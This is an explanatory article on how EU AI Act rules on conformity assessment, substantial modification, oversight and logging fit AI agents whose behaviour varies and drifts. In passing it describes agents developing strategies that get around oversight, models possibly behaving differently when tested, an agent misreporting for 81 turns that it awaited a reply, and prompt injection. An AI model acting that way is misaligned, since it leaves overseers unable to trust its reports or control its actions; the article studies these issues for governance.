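# Legal demands for predictable, auditable systems and the open-ended behaviour of AI agents

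## What the law asks of a system and why agents make it hard to give

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps, choosing its own actions and carrying them out through software tools. Companies use agents to answer customers, screen job applications, write code and pay invoices. Much of the law that applies to this work is based on an older kind of machine. The maker of such a machine can say what it is for, test it and get it approved, and an investigator can work out what it did if something goes wrong.

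Agents fit that description poorly, and lawyers have not yet agreed on how to define them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU AI Act does not define agents. The paper describes them by five traits: they plan, use outside tools, take intermediate steps that nobody approves individually, change something in the world, and adjust to the results. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) also sees no consensus on a definition, and its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) relies on a similar list of common features.

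### A refund, step by step

Suppose a customer writes to a shop to say her kettle arrived cracked and ask for a refund. The shop's agent consists of a language model, written instructions, a set of tools, and a program called the harness that connects them.

The harness gives the model the customer's message, the instructions and a list of the tools. The model answers with a tool call, which is a request to another program, in this case to look up the customer's orders. The harness runs the search and returns a £40 order placed eleven days ago. The model then requests the shop's refund policy, finds that damaged goods qualify within thirty days, and requests a payment of £40. Once the payment is confirmed, it makes a tool call to email the customer and stops.

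Nobody wrote that sequence down beforehand. On another day the same agent might ask for a photograph, offer a replacement, add the delivery charge to the refund or pass the case to a member of staff, and a reasonable manager could defend any of these. But the model only produces text that requests a payment, and ordinary software determines whether the payment goes through. Most technical controls on agents operate between the request and its execution.

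### What "predictable" and "auditable" can mean

Predictability is the extent to which one can say, before a system is used, what it will do, or at least what it will not do. A regulator who wants a predictable refund agent may want a forecast of the exact action, such as that the agent will respond to a given message by refunding exactly £40. Or the regulator may want a guarantee that, whatever the message, the agent will not pay out more than £100 or open other customers' records.

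Auditability is the extent to which an authorised outsider can establish afterwards what a system did, on whose authority and under which rules. It does not require anyone to predict the system's behaviour in advance.

Regulators have ordinary reasons for wanting systems to be predictable and auditable. Prior approval is of little use unless the system in use resembles the one the approver examined. Fair treatment means that two customers with the same cracked kettle should get the same answer. To assign liability for a wrong payment, a court has to reconstruct whether the shop's instructions, the model or a faulty payment service caused it. Learning from accidents also depends on reconstructing what happened. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) look to aviation and nuclear power as examples. Certification in those fields requires systems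 to behave consistently, limit the severity of their failures and degrade predictably under stress. The researchers want a similar habit of incident reporting and post-mortem analysis for agents.

An agent's exact behaviour is mostly impossible to predict. Limiting what it can do is an engineering problem, and investigators can reconstruct what it did if somebody kept the right records. Regulators probably don't need exact predictions very often. No shop knows in advance what a human clerk will say to an angry customer, so shops restrict what the clerk can pay out.

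### Where the unpredictability comes from

Some of the variation between runs is due to chance. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of text and normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. Engineers can reduce the randomness with a setting called temperature; at zero the model should always choose the most likely fragment. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, none newer than mid-2026, five times on each task, with temperature at zero wherever the supplier offered the setting. Results still differed between runs. Rounding differences in the arithmetic, which can depend on how busy the server is, may change which fragment the model chooses, and later text builds on that choice. The agents tended to use the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, which is a problem for an auditor who has to confirm that an identity check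 came before a payment. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) also examines ambiguous instructions and differing plans as possible causes of variation.

An agent that takes six steps with ten tools to choose from can follow a million different sequences, and each call can also carry different amounts, names and messages, so no tester can test them all. IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, the range of actions its tools and permissions allow, from its autonomy, the degree to which it decides its own steps. For example, the refund agent would have less autonomy under a stricter procedure and a smaller action-space without its email tool. Agents that operate a whole computer through the screen and keyboard have the widest action-space, since they can do almost anything on it that a person could.

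Many agents also keep notes between sessions. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested whether stored preferences, such as impatience or a concern with costs, affect tasks where they do not belong. Across 105 scenarios, such notes silently shifted the values that models put into their tool calls. All eight models were susceptible. Their rates of degraded values were between 38% and 83%, compared with 5% to 12% when the notes were neutral. The researchers refined the scenarios to bring the effect out, so these rates do not represent ordinary office use. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) studied conditions closer to everyday use, in which agents complete many harmless tasks, and also found that violations became more frequent as memory accumulated.

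An agent's surroundings also change. The shop may move its order database, rename a field or rewrite the refund policy. In experiments by Rabanser and colleagues, most models coped well with failing tools and altered data formats, but many did worse when the instruction was rephrased, which should have been harmless. The researchers caution that they tested only some of the changes agents meet in practice.

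The shop probably rents its model through a fixed network address, and the supplier can replace the model behind that address. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), suppliers publish release notes but rarely disclose which tasks have got worse. A new version can be better on average but worse at particular tasks, which may include the shop's refunds. *Silent Updates* (2026) sets out questions for judging suppliers' handling of such changes, including how many days' notice they give before withdrawing a model and whether they repeat the safety evaluation after an update.

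Interactions with other agents also make a system harder to predict. IMDA gives the example of a customer support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, alongside a revenue protection agent that blocks refunds above a threshold. Each does its job, but the customer is promised a refund and then refused it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that agents that pass their tests individually can still fail as a group, often only after some time. It proposes testing the whole group over many rounds, which is expensive, and harder still when one of the agents belongs to another company.

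### Variation between runs and lasting change

Behavioural drift is a lasting change in an agent's behaviour that occurs after its assessment. It differs from variation between runs. Suppose the shop sends the kettle complaint to its agent 100 times on 1 March and gets 90 refunds and 10 requests for a photograph. That split is variation between runs. If the shop repeats the test on 1 June and gets 60 refunds and 40 requests, the agent itself has probably changed.

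*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that when agents repeated 50 tasks under identical conditions, their scores varied on 18% to 46% of the tasks, depending on the model. Gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so the average score could stay steady while results on individual tasks changed. The amount of variation was also hard to establish, since the model with the 46% figure varied on only 25% of tasks in a separate campaign, which used the larger set of 87 tasks from which the 50 came.

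One changed outcome is therefore almost no evidence of drift. A tester needs repeated runs on the same inputs from before and after the suspected change. Checking the model version is not enough, because *Agent Drift* (2026) describes change that occurs without retraining, through accumulated context and shared memory. A worse record does not prove that the agent has changed either, since the requests may have become harder. The distinction between drift and ordinary variation matters in law because an approver can accept a known range of behaviour in advance, but if the agent drifts, the evidence behind the approval may no longer apply to it.

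### What a clean test record leaves open

Suppose the shop tests its agent *n* times and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that the record leaves reasonably possible, set this chance at 5% and solve for *p*:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

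If an agent completes 300 test runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 1%. An agent with that failure rate would still pass all 300 runs about 5% of the time, and it would fail about 100 times in 10,000 uses. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but 300 runs are too few to show that.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits the underlying result to Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983 and calculates that a 1% rate requires exactly 299 runs. A few hundred clean runs are therefore good evidence against failures that would occur once in a hundred runs, but rare and serious failures are much harder to rule out. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that demonstrating a failure rate of one in a billion would take roughly three billion clean runs. Aviation has a target of that order, one catastrophic error per billion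 flight hours.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that the test inputs represent real use. Three hundred rewordings of the kettle complaint are closer to one independent test than to 300. The calculation also assumes that the agent has not changed since the test, and that the model does not behave differently when it detects a test.

For tasks with several stages, what a clean test record shows also depends on how much progress the agent keeps after a failed attempt. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a dangerous task with four stages, where the agent attempts each stage ten times in testing and never succeeds. They ask how many attempts the agent could then make in real use with at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task, at 97.5% confidence. The answer is at least 169 if every failure sends the agent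 back to the start, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. Both figures assume that success rates in real use are no higher than in the test, which the test does not check.

A second calculation shows how reliability falls as tasks get longer. If a task requires all *N* of its steps to succeed, and each step succeeds independently with probability *r*, the task succeeds with probability *r*ᴺ. A 50-step task therefore succeeds about 61% of the time at 99% reliability per step, and about 95% of the time at 99.9%. To complete 99% of its 50-step tasks, an agent could make only about one error per 5,000 steps.

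This formula underestimates success in some settings. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 linked subtasks, each a small job involving requests to other software. On the 20-subtask chains, pass rates were 33 percentage points higher than the product of the rates for the separate subtasks. One likely reason is that the chains did not require every step, since successful runs typically needed 14 calls for 20 subtasks. The models also differed much more in dependability than in best performance. Their scores for succeeding at least once in five attempts were within seven points of each other, while their scores for succeeding all five times varied by 44 points.

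Errors can also make later errors more likely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for a file location. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Counting these turns as 81 separate failures would miss that they followed from an early mistake that nothing corrected. Across 95 failed runs, errors typically entered in the first fifth of the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Because the sample included only failed runs and a language model annotated them, the figures do not show how often agents catch their own mistakes. The formula is still a fair reason to distrust long tasks, though it is a poor way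 to forecast the outcome of a particular task.

### Logs, permissions and approvals

A log is an automatic record of what happens while a system runs. In the kettle case, it might include the customer's message, every tool call with its values and results, the model version and the text of the refund policy that day. A log helps investigators reconstruct a failure but doesn't prevent one by itself, and a log with a gap can mislead them. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system, the model supplier's content filter had halted the coordinating agent and the harness had then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. An investigator who saw only those answers would blame the wrong component.

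Bounded permissions are technical limits on the data, tools and actions available to an agent. The usual rule for setting them is least privilege, which gives an agent only the access its current task needs. The shop's payment tool, for example, could reject any refund above £100 or to anywhere other than the card used for the order. Because such a limit sits outside the model, it holds even if sampling, memory or a manipulative message changes the model's output. IMDA prefers these limits to written instructions, which an agent may not follow. They make it predictable what the agent will not do, but it can still make mistakes within them, such as issuing a thousand wrong refunds of £40 if there is no cap on the total.

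Staged approval means giving permission in steps, each depending on evidence. These steps can come before release, before a change, before more autonomy or before a single action. At an approval checkpoint, the agent must stop until a person allows the next action. The shop might begin with staff confirming every refund, later let the agent pay up to £20 alone, and raise the limit as the agent's record grows. Stopping an action beforehand is often more useful than restoring the agent to an earlier state afterwards. Restoring the agent's state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, and in most of the others the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Checkpoints become less reliable when people face a stream of requests, because they tire and begin to trust the machine too readily. Approvals also go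 out of date. IMDA advises organisations to define what triggers a fresh review, such as a model update or a change to a tool. But if the supplier makes an update without announcing it, the shop won't know to review it.

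## The EU AI Act: approving a system that may change its behaviour

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, has a rule for when a change to a system ends its approval. The rule comes from product safety law, which lawmakers designed for goods that stay the same until someone alters them. But an agent that keeps notes between sessions may behave a little differently each month without anyone altering it.

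Most of the Act's duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, or because it is such a product itself, as some medical software is. It can also be high-risk because its purpose falls within one of eight areas listed in Annex III, which include employment, education and law enforcement. The Act does not define agents, but the European Commission's help-desk page *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act's definitions of AI systems and models are enough to cover them.

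An agent's legal position therefore depends on what it is used for. The refund agent mostly has to tell customers that they are dealing with a machine. Nannini and colleagues point out that the same kind of software becomes high-risk when it is used to screen CVs.

In a hypothetical example, a software firm sells a recruitment agent to a supermarket chain. Under the Act, the firm is the provider because it develops the system and supplies it under its own name. The chain is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority. The agent reads applications for shop jobs, compares them with the job description, ranks the candidates and books interviews. It refers doubtful cases to a human recruiter.

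### How approval works

The provider first states the system's intended purpose. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) say this statement should be clear and unambiguous. Here it might be "ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs against a written list of skills". The rest of the procedure checks the system against this statement.

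Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process. The provider must identify and reduce the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from the system's intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and repeat this process for as long as the system is in use. One risk is that the recruitment agent ranks women below men with the same experience. A foreseeable misuse is a store manager asking it whom to dismiss.

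Article 14 requires human oversight. People must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, and intervene or stop it, to a degree that suits its risks and autonomy. A person does not have to approve every step. Nannini and colleagues read the article as requiring advance approval where an action is irreversible and would otherwise leave an unacceptable risk. Sending a rejection email might be such an action. They suggest pausing only the steps that depend on the one awaiting approval, so that other work can continue.

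Article 15 requires a system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout its life. Article 12 also requires automatic logging.

Conformity assessment, under Article 43, is how the provider shows, before the system is sold or used, that it meets all these requirements. In most Annex III areas, including employment, the provider assesses its own system, and no outsider has to review it first. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, notes that biometric systems are currently the only ones in Annex III that can require an outside assessor. High-risk products such as medical devices follow the procedure in their own sector's law. The regulation also lists the technologies that outside assessors can apply to handle. That list now includes "Agentic AI", without a definition,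 under a code for emerging technologies.

A provider can make its own assessment easier by following harmonised standards, technical documents that the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU publishes a reference to such a standard in its Official Journal, a system that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the Act. Authorities can still demand the documentation and source code later.

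Article 72 requires the provider to keep monitoring how the system performs after release and whether it still complies. Release is the first time anyone sees the recruitment agent handle large numbers of real applicants.

### When a change ends the approval

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification. It is a change to a system after release that meets two conditions:

1. The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment.
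2. The change affects compliance with the high-risk requirements, or it alters the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

The law treats a substantially modified system as a new one, which needs a new conformity assessment. Anyone other than the provider who makes such a change takes over the provider's duties. So a supermarket chain that substantially modifies its recruitment agent could become legally responsible for the whole product.

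Article 43(4) makes an allowance for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes that the provider determined in advance, at the initial assessment, and described in the technical documentation are not substantial modifications. (The US Food and Drug Administration has a comparable arrangement for medical devices.)

Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, applies the definition of substantial modification to a retailer that buys a system for ranking outside applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer's staff start using it to judge employees for promotion, feed it attendance and performance data, and add a feature that analyses video. Schnurr considers this likely to be a substantial modification if the original assessment did not anticipate it. Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might use the system for all its vacancies, or retrain it regularly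 on the past year's applications. It might use a vendor-supplied control to lower the cut-off for the shortlist, which changes who gets an interview without altering the code or training data. Or the vendor might replace the underlying language model with a newer one.

In all these cases, a lot depends on how many possible changes the provider covered in the first assessment, which Schnurr describes as a strategic choice. A provider that anticipates a wide range of changes avoids reassessment later, but it should have to show that the system complies across that whole range, which takes far more testing. If authorities accept the broad description without the testing, providers can use the allowance to avoid reassessment without showing that the changed system complies.

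The definition also applies to one system at a time. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery, and a second system, from another vendor, uses the score to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first vendor recalibrates its system on newer patients, as planned in its documentation. That update is probably not a substantial modification. But a given score now means something slightly different, so the ward alarm may work less well even though nobody has changed it. Companies that chain agents together can expect the same problem.

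Schnurr wants routine updates to stay outside the rule, so that providers are not afraid to improve their products. As a safeguard, Schnurr also suggests checking periodically whether many small updates have together amounted to a substantial modification. The paper appeared in a series that had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from a lenient rule on updates. For agents, the periodic check seems more valuable than the exemption for routine updates.

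### Three kinds of change in an agent

Nannini and colleagues separate three ways in which an agent's behaviour can change after release, because the law treats them differently.

Anticipated adaptation covers what the provider designed the agent to do. The recruitment agent picks tools from a documented list, looks up the current job description and uses what it read earlier in the same application. If the provider foresaw, tested and documented this behaviour, it does not count as a modification, however much it varies from case to case.

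Continued learning means that the system itself keeps being trained, for example when the provider adjusts the model's weights using recruiters' decisions. Such learning may count as a substantial modification unless the provider covered it in the initial assessment, as Article 43(4) allows.

Emergent drift is the hard case. The agent may find new ways to combine its tools, take on work outside its documented use, develop strategies that get around oversight, or build up a memory that gradually shifts its behaviour. Suppose the recruitment agent keeps notes on the cases it refers, and the notes show that recruiters usually agree with its provisional ranking. Over several months it refers fewer and fewer people, although nobody has retrained it or decided that a human should review fewer applicants.

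The line between these cases depends partly on the provider's documentation. The same note-taking would count as anticipated adaptation if the provider had tested the agent with a full notebook and recorded the effect. That seems right, since the assessment is meant to establish which behaviour somebody has examined. But the law firm Bristows points out that all three kinds of change may look identical from the outside, so a provider that only watches results cannot tell them apart.

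It is also unclear whether the rule covers drift. The Commission's general guide to EU product rules has a test for software changes, but Nannini and colleagues note that its drafters had discrete updates in mind. Unlike an update, drift may have no date or author. They regard this mismatch as the deepest tension in the present framework. Article 3(23) refers to "a change" and does not require that a person intended it, so it could be read to include drift, but no authority has yet settled the point.

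### The argument about untraceable drift

From here Nannini and colleagues reach their most striking conclusion, which is that some high-risk agents cannot lawfully go on the EU market at all. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A provider may release a high-risk system only if it can demonstrate that the system meets the requirements on oversight, accuracy, robustness and logging, and it must be able to monitor compliance afterwards.
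2. The demonstration holds for the range of behaviour that the provider assessed, which includes ordinary variation between runs.
3. An agent's behaviour can drift out of that range after release.
4. If the provider has no replayable record of the agent's tools, memory and rules, it cannot distinguish drift from ordinary variation.
5. It then cannot show that the agent is still within the assessed range, and it cannot tell whether a substantial modification has occurred.
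6. A high-risk agent whose drift is untraceable therefore fails the requirements.

This kind of law puts the burden of proof on the provider. A manufacturer that cannot show its pressure cooker is safe may not sell it, even if it is safe. The same reasoning applies to an agent whose drift nobody can trace, though the agent might not have drifted and might be working perfectly.

Which agents the argument rules out depends on what "untraceable" means. At release there is no drift to trace, so an assessor can only check whether the provider has the means to notice drift later. A recruitment agent that starts each application with an empty memory, uses a fixed list of tools and runs on a model version that the supplier has promised not to change would probably pass, though it would be less useful than an agent that learned from its recruiters. On this reading, the argument rules out only poorly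 monitored agents.

In a footnote, the paper makes the stronger claim that no published methods yet exist for demonstrating conformity despite drift in multi-agent systems. If that is true, every high-risk system built from several drifting agents is currently unlawful, however conscientious its provider. The evidence for this claim is weaker. The paper cites *Agent Drift* as showing that degradation is measurable, though it adds that current monitoring tools are not designed to detect its irregular course. A provider can also avoid part of the problem by restricting what its agents remember and which messages they exchange.

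Step 4 also needs a qualification. Record-keeping cannot reveal every drift, because a small enough change is always indistinguishable from ordinary variation. A requirement to trace all drift would therefore rule out every agent that can drift. The requirement makes sense only if someone decides how large a drift matters and how confident the provider must be of catching it.

### Drift or chance: the recruitment agent's referrals

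During its conformity assessment, the invented recruitment agent handled 5,000 applications and referred 200 of them, or 4%, to a human. The provider listed these referrals among its oversight measures. Some months after release, the provider checked 1,000 live cases and found 28 referrals, or 2.8%.

The standard error gives the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce between two such rates. If nothing has changed, the best estimate of the common rate *p* comes from both samples together, which is 228 referrals in 6,000 cases, or 3.8%. Then:

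standard error = √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/5,000 + 1/1,000)] = √[0.038 × 0.962 × 0.0012] ≈ 0.0066

The standard error is 0.66 percentage points, so the observed gap of 1.2 points is about 1.8 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 7% of the time. By convention, a difference is accepted as real only if that figure is below 5%, so the provider has not established drift. A common variant of the formula, which does not assume a shared rate, gives 2.0 standard errors, just past the conventional threshold. A provider that chose its formula after seeing the data could therefore choose whether to report drift.

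The result also does not show that the agent is unchanged. If the true rate had fallen to 2.8%, a check of 1,000 cases would miss the fall more than half the time. The provider would need about 2,900 live cases for an 80% chance of detecting it. Changes that affect only some applicants are even harder to detect. If people over 55 make up 100 of the 1,000 cases, an unchanged agent that refers 4% of cases would refer about four of them on average, but roughly 9% of the time it would refer one or none.

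The live applicants may also differ from those in the assessment. For example, more of them may be experienced cashiers, about whom the agent has less reason to be uncertain.

Versioned snapshots would help with this last problem. A snapshot is a saved copy of the agent's state at a given moment, including its tools, memory and rules, and it should also identify the model version. Nannini and colleagues recommend taking one at regular intervals. The provider could then run the same 1,000 live applications through both the assessed version and the current one, so that differences between groups of applicants can't affect the comparison. Suppose the assessed version refers 40 applicants and the current version 28, with 25 referred by both. Then 15 are referred only by the assessed version and three only by the current one. If nothing had changed, these 18 disagreements should split about evenly.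 A split this lopsided would occur less than 1% of the time, so the same gap of 1.2 points is now good evidence of a change.

The provider can then find the cause by testing the old memory with the new model, and the new memory with the old model. This works only if the supplier still offers the old model and the provider has kept the results the tools returned at the time.

Setting thresholds in advance guards against interpreting the data generously. Before release, the provider might commit itself to a review whenever the agent refers fewer than 96 people (3.2%) in a batch of 3,000 for human review. If the agent still referred people at its assessed rate of 4%, this rule would trigger a needless review in about one batch in a hundred, and if the rate had fallen to 2.8%, it would trigger one in about nine batches out of ten. But at 1,000 applications a month, each batch takes three months,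 by which time an agent referring 2.8% would have sent about 36 fewer people to human review than the assessed agent would have.

Crossing the threshold would not prove a substantial modification. The agent may refer fewer people because it now correctly handles some cases it used to pass on, so somebody has to check whether compliance has suffered. Nannini and colleagues want providers to have a written procedure for that decision. Schnurr suggests that official guidance could include numerical thresholds where feasible. Until it does, providers will set their own thresholds and have an incentive to make them loose.

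### Whether a general agent has a purpose to assess

Thresholds are only possible because the recruitment agent has one job. Faroldi (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Limits of Risk-Based Regulation*, argues that the procedure cannot work for a sufficiently general agent. Risk assessment needs a definite purpose, a limited set of foreseeable misuses, and some idea of how likely and severe the harms are. A purpose such as "helping users" is too broad to identify any risks, and any narrower purpose would misdescribe the product. There are only a few ways to misuse a coffee machine, but an agent can combine its actions in sequences that no developer thought of. Its actions also change its surroundings, and so change the probability of harm. Faroldi concludes that better data or more careful testing would not solve these problems.

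Faroldi makes an exception for agents in restricted settings, such as a coding agent confined to an isolated test environment. An assessor could list the constraints such an agent must respect, estimate the probability that it breaks each one, and add these up into a measure of risk. The recruitment agent would probably qualify, and its referral threshold is a simple case of the idea. For general agents, Faroldi proposes an approach closer to the way law governs people, in which agents understand legal norms and treat them as reasons to act. This is a research programme that a regulator could not apply to a product today.

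The objection is right about the most general agents, but a provider can often choose how general to make its agent. Nannini and colleagues say the operator of a general agent platform can either exclude uses such as employment and credit, through both contracts and technical limits, or design for the strictest category of use it can foresee.

This works less well where nobody decides on the use. Schnurr describes a company that gives all its employees a general assistant. Personnel staff first use it to summarise CVs, and some then use it to compare candidates systematically. If the assistant is an agent connected to the company's systems, it may carry out part of a recruitment task on its own initiative while pursuing a broader goal. Under Article 25, a company that gives an AI system a new, high-risk purpose becomes its provider. Schnurr finds this rule ill-suited to a purpose that emerges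 from the agent's own behaviour, and there is no earlier assessment to compare the change with. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the Commission's draft guidelines extend high-risk classification to agentic systems that coordinate linked actions serving a high-risk purpose. That would help to classify the assistant, but it leaves open who should have assessed it.

Donnelly is more optimistic in *The EU AI Act bends for agentic AI. It need not break*, written for a company that sells AI governance software. Donnelly argues that the Act's definitions cover agents comfortably but its working obligations fit them poorly. For example, an agent may pick tools from a changing online registry. Counting every new tool as a substantial modification would require constant reassessment, which is absurd, but counting none would let serious changes go unassessed. Donnelly thinks that standards, guidance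 and codes of practice can resolve much of this without a new law, but that two problems would need legislation. The Act's division into providers and deployers has no place for the owner of a tool that an agent finds while running, and standards alone cannot turn a one-off assessment into a continuous one. The second problem is a large concession, because continuous assessment is what an agent with drifting behaviour needs most.

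*The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) identifies five gaps in the Act's working obligations, the first of which is performance. The accuracy requirement assumes that a task has a right answer, but many tasks for agents have none. An agent that allocates housing assistance, for example, has to balance speed, fairness and fraud prevention. The robustness requirement fits agents better, but it mainly covers technical backups and barely covers objectives that shift gradually or failures that appear only after long use. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), the longer study behind the article, describes an agent that ran an office vending machine. An improved version did much better at the offices of its developer, Anthropic, but at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console.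 Its performance at Anthropic was a poor guide to its performance at the newspaper, which is a difficulty for a procedure that relies on an assessment before release.

The second gap concerns misuse. Gardhouse and Oueslati note that the Act requires the makers of the largest models to address malicious use, while the provider of an agent has only general cybersecurity duties. The Act's list of attacks omits prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read. Nannini and colleagues interpret the cybersecurity duties more broadly. They argue that a high-risk agent must resist outsiders' attempts to alter its use, so its provider must limit its permissions through controls outside the model. If authorities accept this interpretation, the gap is smaller than it appears.

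On privacy, the Act's data rules are designed for a finite set of data that the provider can protect before release, but an agent keeps collecting data as it works. On equity, the Act relies mainly on non-binding provisions to spread the benefits of agents beyond well-resourced users. Its main tool for fair decisions is the fundamental rights impact assessment, which does not cover private employers' systems, so the supermarket chain would not have to carry one out for its recruitment agent.

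The last gap is in oversight. Article 14 calls for a way to stop the system, on the assumption that stopping leaves things in a safe state. But if an agent has already sent half of a batch of rejection emails, there is no safe state to return to. Gardhouse and Oueslati would put more weight on technical infrastructure, such as logging and automatic anomaly detection, because a human supervisor cannot keep up with an agent's speed. They suggest guidance from the Commission's AI Office and harmonised standards that explicitly cover agents. In practice, they are asking for the Act to be adapted to agents in the way that Donnelly expects.

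### Dates, standards and guidance

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III, but the European Union's amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028. The law firm Cooley gives the original deadline as 2 August 2027. The reason given in the regulation is delays in preparing the standards and setting up the national authorities.

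This makes part of the argument about untraceable drift out of date. In April 2026 Nannini and colleagues called their conclusion "the current legal position, not a future regulatory risk". That was premature even then, and elsewhere the paper limits the claim to systems that reach the market after the rules start to apply. The reasoning may well hold from December 2027. Until then, these rules do not stop a provider from selling a recruitment agent whose drift nobody can trace, though other law, such as data protection law, already applies to it.

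The standards are behind schedule. In early 2026 only the draft on quality management had completed its public consultation. The drafts on risk management, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity had not, and the standards bodies were aiming to finish by the end of the year. In May, Gardhouse and Oueslati reported that the standards were still unfinished. The July regulation cites the delay as a reason for the new dates.

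The European Commission has published little guidance on agents. It released draft guidelines on classification on 19 May 2026, but was still preparing separate guidelines on substantial modification, which would have to address drift, when Schnurr wrote in June. The Commission describes its regulatory thinking on agents as "only preliminary", though it has invited bids for work on evaluating their safety and security. It must also publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. Providers of recruitment agents will then have three months to apply it.

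A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt unless its design changes significantly after that date. A system qualifies if the provider lawfully sold at least one unit of the same type and model before then. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. A recruitment agent first sold to a private company in November 2027 could therefore remain outside the rules for years. The exemption ends when there is a significant change in design, which is worded differently from the test for a substantial modification. An agent whose notes have led it to refer fewer applicants arguably still has its original design, so drift alone might never bring it under the Act. A new underlying model is more likely to count as a change of design, and because suppliers replace their models so often, many of these exemptions may be short.

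## Logging duties and what a log can prove

To show that an agent has not drifted, or that a person reviewed its doubtful cases, a provider needs records of what the agent did. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to produce such records but does not specify most of what they must contain.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must capture events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and events that the provider and deployer need for monitoring. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who verified the result. The provider of a recruitment agent has no such list and must decide what to record.

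Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Article 26 places the same duty on deployers, and each party has to keep only the logs under its control. Neither article binds the owner of an outside tool, such as a payment company, whose records may be the most useful in a dispute.

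The six-month minimum for keeping logs can be too short. The provider of the recruitment agent needed three months to collect each batch of 3,000 applications, so the minimum covers only two batches. A rejected applicant might not hear of a pattern of age discrimination until a year later. The European Union's amending regulation lets the Commission's AI Office order companies under its direct supervision to retain data, but an order cannot recover logs a company has already deleted. Logs also contain personal data, which is a reason not to keep them forever.

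Most refund agents fall outside these duties. Nannini and colleagues class customer service agents as high-risk only when they are part of decisions on credit or insurance. A shop will still want to keep a log to settle disputes with customers and explain its losses to its accountants.

### What the draft standards add

Two unfinished standards should give providers more detail. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, describes a division of labour between them. The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, supplies the technical content. The European one, prEN 18229-1, connects it to the Act, so that providers who follow it can eventually benefit from a presumption of compliance. In September 2026 the international text was at the final-draft stage and the European one was awaiting approval, according to Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. The catalogue entry for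 the European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, gives a publication date of 30 May 2027, about six months before the first high-risk duties begin. (CEN is the European Committee for Standardization.)

An earlier draft of the international standard called for log entries during routine operation, automated checks and human interventions, with details such as error messages, retries and timestamps. The German engineering association VDE notes in its summary *EU AI Act* (2025) that the draft set no fixed format. Two compliant logs may therefore record quite different information.

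The European draft interprets traceability in Article 12 more specifically, as the ability to reconstruct enough of a system's functioning for an authority or provider to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. Both are in doubt when an agent's behaviour drifts. The draft's definition of an event also includes an expected change that does not occur, which would cover an approval that was due but never given. Where a foreseeable harm is irreversible, providers would have to keep logs until somebody can identify the harm and attribute it, which may take much longer than six months.

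### What a useful log contains

A useful log for an agent that pays refunds would contain at least the following records, illustrated here with a €260 refund for a broken chair.

| Record | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of the model, harness, instructions and tools | The model the shop requested and the one that actually answered | Whether this was the agent the shop tested |
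| Inputs | The customer's message and the refund policy the agent retrieved | What information the agent acted on |
| Tool calls with their arguments | Refund €260 on order 7731 to the original card | What the agent tried to do |
| Permissions in force | No refund above €200 without approval | What the agent could do at that moment |
| Approvals | A named employee approved up to €260 on order 7731 at 10:02 | Who authorised the action, and for how much |
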